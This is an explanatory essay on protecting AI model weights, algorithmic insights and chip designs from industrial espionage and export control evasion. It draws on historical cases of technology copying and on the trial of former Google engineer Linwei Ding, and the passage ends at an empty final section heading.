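# Protecting AI know-how and model weights from industrial espionage and export control evasion

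## What is protected, and why written knowledge is hard to keep

Industrial espionage means obtaining a firm's confidential information without its permission, usually for a competitor or a foreign government. In artificial intelligence, the targets are the companies that train the most capable models and those that design and make the chips the models run on. These companies defend themselves with computer security, employment contracts and lawsuits. Governments add export controls, which are laws requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users. A rival can legally get past some of these defences, for instance by hiring an engineer or studying a product that anyone can buy.

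The rival's gain depends on what it obtains. A copied model can be used immediately if the recipient has the computers to run it. A copied technique is of little direct use to someone who cannot train a model. An experienced engineer brings knowledge that no file contains.

### What an AI developer can lose

The most obvious asset is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The developer also holds the source code that trains and runs the model, and the training data, some gathered from public sources and some written by people the developer paid. The developer depends on staff who have trained large models before and on specialised chips, which other firms often design and manufacture from closely held drawings.

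Algorithmic insights are less tangible. They are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some improve the main training run, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after that run, and a third group makes the finished model answer faster, more cheaply or better.

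These assets differ in form, in how an outsider gets hold of them, and in whether the owner would notice:

| Asset | Form | How an outsider gets it | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files | Copying the files | Possibly, since moving that much data leaves traces |
| Source code | Text files on many machines | Copying the files or photographing a screen | Often not, since engineers copy code all day |
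| Training data | Very large collections of files | Copying them, or gathering the public part afresh | Possibly, for a bulk copy |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, conversation, memory | Reading, listening, hiring, or inference from a product | Rarely |
| Chip designs | Drawings, design files, process documents | Copying files, or taking a finished chip apart | Sometimes for copied files, rarely for a dismantled chip |
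| Chips | Physical goods | Theft, purchase through a middleman, or use over a network | Yes if a chip goes missing, often not if a buyer resells it |
| Experienced staff | People | Hiring them | Yes, though not what they remember |

Weights and insights differ most in how useful they are once stolen. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately and adapt it with a little further training, but has only that one model. An insight can be applied to every model the recipient trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have used it to improve every language model they built afterwards.

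The RAND study also gives a sense of how valuable this know-how is. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The computing power needed therefore fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year. At that average rate, a developer whose techniques are one year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result.

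A stolen recipe also spares the thief the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that it said excluded earlier research and trial runs. Analysts cited in the RAND study put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not the cost of the research, but it suggests that following a finished recipe costs much less than developing one. The recipient still needs its own chips, data and engineers, or a better-equipped buyer for the secret.

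### Codified and tacit knowledge

In *The Tacit Dimension* (2009, first published 1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. Writers on technology have built on this to distinguish codified from tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is recorded as text, code, drawings or data, which others can copy without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

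A training script is codified knowledge. The program specifies the model's size, its training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. An engineer at another company who has the script, the data and enough chips can start the same run without meeting the person who wrote it.

Engineers also have to judge whether that run is going well. They watch the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, which should fall smoothly over weeks but often does not. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of how its developers trained a family of open-source language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, describes sharp jumps in the loss that kept occurring late into training. The developers scored each jump by how abnormal the loss was compared with its recent history, and they responded with restarts and rollbacks, which return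 a run to an earlier saved state. A formula can flag a jump after it happens, but deciding whether to wait for the curve to recover or throw away days of work takes someone who has seen such curves before.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much of this judgment could be written down. In its tests, a forecaster saw the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, description and code, and predicted the rest of the curve. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program that used no information about the experiment itself. On the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the best language model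 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. But no method, language model or otherwise, could reliably tell failing runs from healthy ones in advance, which is the judgment laboratories pay experienced staff for.

The boundary can shift, though. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on public logs of past runs, and it matched the best large model at predicting loss curves but trailed it at predicting rewards. Giving a forecaster the records of related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. So a laboratory's old training logs probably hold, in copyable form, part of what its senior engineers have learned, and a thief would gain more by taking them along with the scripts.

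### Why written knowledge leaks

Codified knowledge is hard to protect for reasons that have little to do with AI. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. A firm would notice a missing truckload of chips, but it may not learn that a design document was copied until a competitor's product reveals it years later, if it learns at all. Nobody can undo the loss, either. A court can order a defendant to return documents and delete files, but it cannot make a reader forget them, and it can seldom be certain that no other copy exists.

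Written knowledge is also hard to keep because it is useful only if people read it. To apply an insight, the developer has to show it to engineers, to the staff who run the computing clusters and perhaps to contractors. Each of them is an insider, someone with legitimate access who could pass it on. Using a secret also means keeping it in more forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, each form can leak in its own way, through copied code, a stolen document or a careless conversation.

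Model weights have some protection because the files are large and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. Insights often lack this protection because they can be short enough to pass on in conversation. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call. The RAND study found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. That finding rests on a literature scan and the views of twenty experts, so it is better evidence of how secrets could leak than of how often they do.

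A secret technique can also lose its value without a leak, because other researchers may discover it independently or find a better one. Some advantages last only weeks. For many insights, protection can therefore at most delay competitors.

### Trade secrets and export controls

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not register it. The American federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers methods, techniques, processes and code, "whether tangible or intangible". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, words the same test in *Trade Secret—Defined*, which begins with whether the information is "actually secret" and goes on to the owner's precautions. Patents require publication, so they cannot keep a training technique secret, and according to *Private Accountability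 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code. This protection is uncertain because nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies without examining the code, which puts the secret at risk, so most firms just assert that they have a trade secret. When the code of a supposedly proprietary breathalyser came to light in an American case, it consisted mainly of general algorithms that arguably would not have qualified.

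An export control protects a state's interest instead of an owner's. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the United States restricts items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security, and items whose restriction would significantly further its foreign policy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sending technology abroad electronically and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A conversation or a look at the equipment can count as a release. Whether a release needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the user.

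The two bodies of law therefore deal with different losses. Trade secret law helps only an owner who has lost something against its will. Export controls also apply to an owner who agrees to a sale, since the U.S. Code extends them to exports under a purchase contract, a joint venture or a "voluntary decision". Conversely, theft by a local competitor can ruin a company without any export taking place.

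Publication ends trade secret protection, because generally known information cannot be a trade secret. With a few exceptions, it also takes information outside the American export regulations. A company may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled technique to one foreign engineer but not to publish it for everyone.

### Theft, breach of contract, hiring, imitation and evasion

Theft here means acquiring a secret by what American law calls improper means: stealing, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic spying, or getting someone to break a duty of secrecy. It includes exfiltration, which is moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission, even when an employee does so with a valid password. A company that acquires a secret from someone else is also liable for misappropriation if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly.

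Breach of contract means breaking a promise, such as one in a confidentiality agreement or a model's terms of use. It often overlaps with theft, because breaking a duty of secrecy is itself an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. But a contract can also cover things that aren't secret. If a developer's terms forbid customers to train competing models on its model's answers, a customer who does so breaches those terms even if none of the answers contained a trade secret.

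Hiring a rival's engineer is normally lawful, and it is the main way tacit knowledge moves. Trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements may hold back specific information but do not stop expertise and methods from spreading as researchers change jobs. The pool of researchers is also international. The paper reports that, as of 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China, though where they studied is not evidence that any of them took anything.

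The lawsuits are about where hiring ends and theft begins. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken, and on 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) that Judge Rita Lin held xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. An employer that loses staff to a rival therefore needs evidence of what the rival did, beyond the departures themselves.

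Imitation can also be lawful. The U.S. Code expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of improper means, so a competitor may take apart a chip it has bought or work out a technique from what a product visibly does. Outsiders could easily notice and copy the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible sign for an imitator to work from.

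Evading export controls does not have to involve a secret or an unwilling owner. In diversion, a permitted buyer or country passes controlled goods on to a forbidden user, and the manufacturer may have been paid in full and suspect nothing. Remote access means using controlled chips over a network, so no goods move. One act can also be several kinds of violation. An engineer who copies controlled chip drawings and takes them to a new employer abroad may have broken a contract, stolen a trade secret and exported technology without a licence. The former employer can forgive the breach of contract and the theft, but not the unlicensed export.

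## What earlier cases show about copying technology

A thief who takes only a company's files may not get far if the files don't capture the judgment of experienced staff. Attempts to copy cotton machinery, a laser, the atomic bomb and memory chips between the 1780s and the 1980s give some evidence of how far owners can rely on this. Some of the copiers had thousands of pages to work from, others had very little on paper, and not all of them could ask someone who had done the work before.

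### Britain's bans on exporting machines and workers

Eighteenth-century Britain led the world in textile machinery and used the criminal law to protect its lead. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machinery and the emigration of artisans. The penalties suggest that legislators feared losing workers more than losing equipment. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who exported textile tools forfeited them and was fined £200, while anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate was fined £500 and imprisoned for a year.

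They had reason to worry about the workers. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine suited to fine yarn, arrived in Philadelphia from England. Joseph Hague could not assemble it, although he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, an earlier type of machine, about eight years before. Jeremy takes the episode as evidence that a new kind of machine was at first of little use abroad without a mechanic who already understood it.

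Samuel Slater copied British cotton-spinning machines in the United States from memory. He had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frames. He decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to a machine builder and was supporting a society to promote manufacturing. He landed in New York in 1789, by the usual account without drawings, and went on to Rhode Island, where he built Arkwright-type machines for a merchant firm. By the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power at Pawtucket, the first lasting success of its kind in the United States.

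The British bans did not stop this traffic. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at meal or closing times, and lured workers away with high wages. In France, employers used contracts and debts to keep the workers, and sent some back to England to fetch the latest machines and recruit more artisans. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), which traces enforcement through Board of Trade records, concludes that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. Parliament repealed many of the laws in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on exporting machinery until 1843. For almost twenty years, a mechanic could therefore lawfully take abroad his knowledge of a machine that he might not be allowed to ship. The mathematician Charles Babbage objected in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter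 he wrote in the 1830s, that the export ban had sacrificed machine makers' interests.

Before the repeal was complete, Parliament asked British industrialists how much foreigners could learn from drawings. London engineers led by Henry Maudslay thought that the French needed only the drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said that even a scale model was not enough and that a copyist needed a full-size machine. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines and "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy suggests that both sides were generalising from their own workshops. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal, and someone with such tools could get far more out of a drawing than someone working by hand. He probably overestimated what foreign rivals could do with drawings, but only until they acquired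 the same tools.

Once Americans had mechanics who had built and adapted the early machines, they could learn improvements from plans alone, which made plans worth stealing. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810–11, and Zachariah Allen brought back plans for cloth-finishing machines in 1825.

### The TEA laser

The witnesses of 1824 were guessing at what foreigners could do, but in 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins questioned the people copying a technology. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the laser in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970.

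Gas lasers become more powerful at higher pressure, but at high pressure an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. They also sent the discharge across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. This design is called a "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

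Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists at length and toured the laboratories. Later he visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using journal articles, unpublished drafts and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in or sent out staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. Learning from an intermediary who had only read about the laser was not enough. Two respondents described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

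Some of the missing knowledge was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough detail to prove it had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

Other knowledge was missing because the builders did not know they had it. Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a wire running from a capacitor to the top electrode, but not that the wire has to be short. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire would be long and have too much inductance for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

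Written instructions could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that this shape had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem alone.

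The study covers a handful of laboratories in one new field, which Collins chose because it would illustrate his argument well. He did not claim that written sources could never be enough. One British and one French laboratory built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, so a skilled group could come close to the same result by its own route. The literature also improved. A later article gave scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

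### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists in the 1940s had many stolen documents but, unlike the laser builders, could not call the original laboratory with questions. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, wrote in September 1944 of reviewing a new batch of about 3,000 pages. After the war, a physicist who joined the department handling atomic espionage found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working at Los Alamos, passed on a description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, followed that design closely.

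By that measure the espionage succeeded. But even with the stolen information, the Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb after starting its all-out effort in 1945, longer than the roughly three years the Manhattan Project took from its founding in 1942 to its first test.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a nuclear bomb. Even the first designers underestimated its importance. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

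The four years the Soviet Union took are a poor measure of tacit knowledge, though. The country also had to find uranium and build a reactor and a plutonium plant while recovering from a devastating war, and no blueprint would have removed that work. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, begins with an incomplete list of what a state needs for a bomb, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money, scientists and institutions able to manage large construction projects. Lacking any of these can delay a state that is copying a design it understands perfectly.

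MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that if the nuclear powers stopped designing weapons and the designers retired without training successors, the tacit part of the knowledge would disappear. Nuclear weapons would then have been "uninvented", in an important though qualified sense, and a later programme would partly have to reinvent them. Skills that are hard to steal are therefore also hard to preserve, and an organisation can lose them when a team breaks up.

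An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s is evidence to the contrary. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore tested whether three young physicists with no weapons experience could produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified material, and judged that they had. So trained physicists could get through the design stage without meeting a weapons designer. The experiment has less bearing on MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about manufacture, because the three never had to build anything.

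### East Germany and the Western embargo

The bomb was a single project with priority for a superpower's resources, whereas East Germany used espionage across its whole economy, largely in response to a Western embargo. From the early Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with the communist bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The controls initially concentrated on weapons and later covered a growing range of dual-use goods, which are civilian products that could also serve a military purpose. They tightened again after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

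A firm that could not buy a technology could ask the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, to obtain it. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. The application received a number like any other order, and informants delivered parts of the technology in 1988.

The Stasi's database of such deliveries survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In a 2017 working paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used it to measure what the deliveries were worth. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants supplied between 1968 and 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. The economists used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds concerned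 computers and electronics.

They then asked whether East German sectors that received more information went on to catch up faster with the same sectors in West Germany. Their measure was total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, they estimated:

Δ log(W/E) = ρ × (items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × log(W/E) + sector effects + year effects + error

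W and E are West and East German productivity in a sector, and Δ is the change over the next three years. The items variable counts those that arrived over the previous three years, per million euros of the East German sector's output. The patent gap stands in for differences in ordinary research, and the θ term accounts for the tendency of sectors further behind to catch up faster. A negative ρ means that espionage narrowed the gap. The estimate of ρ was −0.049, so a sector that received 1.4 more items per million euros (one standard deviation) closed the gap by a further 6.9 percentage points over three years.

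This estimate could be misleading if the Stasi had directed its informants to sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated it using only the variation in information that came from where informants already worked in 1970, and again using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. The flow of information to East Berlin also had no general relationship with productivity in 18 other developed countries, as one would expect if the Stasi kept the information to itself.

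The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) in the *American Economic Review*, estimates a larger total effect than the working paper did. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Espionage therefore raised the ratio by about 15% (1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15). The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives Glitz and Meyersson's estimate of the returns as roughly 10 billion euros a year. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the gain. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable", according to the working paper.

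Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while patenting in the same West German sectors did not change. The working paper's estimate implies that the same 1.4 extra items per million euros were associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications, compared with an East German average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure, because a firm working from stolen designs has less to patent even if its engineers do as much work. Still, Meyersson concluded in a *Science* article reposted by OODA Loop that espionage is a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

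Electronics, the Stasi's main target, shows how limited the gains could be. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most successful buyers of forbidden technology. In 1985 he agreed to pay the Japanese company Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. Two years later, another of Toshiba's illegal sales, to the Soviet Union, came to light. The company offered to return 95% of the money if the East Germans destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger made a copy of the designs, destroyed it in front of Toshiba's representatives, and kept the originals.

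East Germany had the designs, as well as machinery and help from the company that developed the chip. Yet each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54. The factories struggled to create sterile production areas, and bottlenecks in the planned economy delayed mass production. A lack of tacit knowledge was probably part of the problem, but even Toshiba's best engineers would have had to work with the same suppliers and planners.

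Zatlin's conclusion that Ronneberger's successes did nothing to narrow the technological gap can be reconciled with Glitz and Meyersson's findings. Glitz and Meyersson estimate how much worse East Germany would have done across all sectors without espionage. In computers and electronics, their figures show the gap widening, with West German productivity going from 376% above the East German level in 1972 to 416% above it in 1989. Stolen information may have slowed the industry's relative decline without making it competitive.

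### Who can use what they steal

In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm's own research both produces new results and builds the firm's ability to recognise and use results from elsewhere, which they called absorptive capacity. A company that has never worked in a field may not know which of its rival's documents matter, let alone what is missing from them.

The Stasi data fit this idea. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into quarters by the size of the productivity gap, and the effect of information was strongest where East Germany was closest to the West, with an estimate of −0.388. The estimates for the next two quarters were −0.128 and −0.065. Where East Germany was furthest behind, the estimate was −0.032, too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced sectors were better able to use the material.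 If so, the fall in domestic research would also have weakened East Germany's ability to use what its spies brought in later.

Tacit knowledge therefore protects its owner least against the strongest competitors. A laboratory that already trains large models has staff who can fill the gaps in a stolen training recipe, as American mechanics could with loom plans once they had built simpler machines. The same recipe might be of little use to a company that has never trained a large model, just as the crated spinning mule was of little use in Philadelphia.

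A copier without that experience can hire people who have it, which is why Britain punished recruiters so severely. Slater's employers got a working mill by hiring one experienced immigrant, and several of the laser laboratories learned by exchanging staff. Chinese recruitment of engineers from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, has the same purpose. Practical experience seems to matter more than reading, since intermediaries who had not built a laser themselves failed to teach anyone else to build one. But one person's experience is not always enough. Los Alamos needed thousands of people, and a modern chip factory depends on outside suppliers, which a copier cannot acquire by hiring engineers.

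That leaves the owner with a delay, whose value depends on how fast the field moves. The six months that one British laboratory could have saved on its electrodes would hardly matter to a cotton mill that expected to run the same machines for decades. At the 2012–2023 rate of algorithmic progress in language models, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40% in six months, so a stolen technique may be out of date by the time a rival gets it to work.

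## The theft of Google's AI infrastructure files

Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, a Google software engineer named Linwei Ding copied about 14,000 pages of internal documents to a personal account. Many of them were about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He was looking for work in China at the time, and he later founded a company there. Because the case went to trial, Google's security staff had to explain publicly how they had missed the copying, and the jury saw Ding's private messages about his plans.

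### What Ding took

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and worked for two American chip firms before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software for the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. These models are too big for a single chip, so engineers split the work among thousands, and software has to keep them busy and pass data between them. Google uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs.

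The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs: the chip's internal specifications, the machines that hold it and the software that runs it. Two cover the machines and software Google built around its GPUs, and the last two cover a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Ding had a large written description of how to build and run the computers, but no category included model weights or a recipe for training a particular model.

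He took 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them contained trade secrets. Those 105 documents came to 2,425 pages, about a sixth of all the pages he took, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business.

### The two companies in China

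In August 2020, Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies with little success. One company thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another worried that people used to working with Google's infrastructure, most of which Google had built itself, might not adapt elsewhere.

Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security startup, was more interested. Ding had a video call with its chairman, Yuan Ye, in May 2022 and made his first upload on 21 May. In June, Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), and he accepted without telling Google. He uploaded nearly 600 documents in the first three months of copying.

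In August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. American law draws roughly the same line between a trade secret and an employee's general skill, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

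After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Ding and Yuan planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer to train language models. They sought $5–8 million from investors but did not get it. One venture capital firm wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical detail.

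Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup incubator that invests $300,000 in each company it accepts in return for a 7% stake. Prosecutors alleged that he gave a Google vice-president as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. MiraclePlus accepted him, and at its investor conference in November he presented a plan to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. Zhisuan then had two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and its list of prospective customers included several state-owned companies.

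### The checks that failed

According to the US Department of Justice, Google logged file transfers, limited network access from China and restricted sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Prosecutors had reason to list these safeguards, because they legally had to show that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

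The software that monitored uploads looked for identifying details in a document, such as its author or the internal folder it came from. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's way of copying removed those details. The team also had about six million uploads and downloads from company devices to look through every day.

In December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days. Google could have seen from Ding's laptop's network address that he was abroad, but nobody noticed that this conflicted with the badge records. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after Google required staff to return to the office.

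One alert did work in early December, when Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files, some with information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had logs of the earlier uploads, but it searched them only about three weeks later, after someone outside the company reported his presentation in Beijing. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload.

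By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. Google cut off his access and went to the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his home the next day. He had bulk-deleted the files from his work laptop, but the logs and his cloud accounts still held the evidence.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not kept the documents secret. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice. This claim is hard to reconcile with the indictment's description of restricted access. The jury evidently thought Google had protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets, but that requires less protection than stopping an employee who wants to take them.

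### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant took a trade secret without permission, intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that this would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant took a trade secret intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it.

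| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty on seven counts | Guilty on seven counts |
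| Judge, summer 2026 | Upheld the convictions | Acquitted on all seven |

A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft. A February 2025 indictment increased the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of espionage, one for each category of secrets.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had not disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025, holding that the crime requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). An engineer can therefore commit economic espionage before passing the information to anyone. But Chhabria already doubted that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than to profit from an opportunity it offered.

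The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. In June 2026, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Espionage was harder to prove, partly because of the dates. Prosecutors had based their theft case on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. They replied that he could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed to December 2023, when he copied the files from his cloud account to his own laptop while seeking state customers. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft. He also said that prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one,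 at the hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

On 20 August 2026, the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023, Ding had developed only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The judge's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), defence lawyers Adams and Brown observe that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent.

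The outcome might have been different if Ding had secured state customers before he started copying. But prosecutors have also failed in cases where the link to the state was much closer. Daily Journal reported that Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, was acquitted of economic espionage. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped its charges against the state-owned Pangang companies mid-trial, in a case over a white pigment.

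### The sentence and the sanctions

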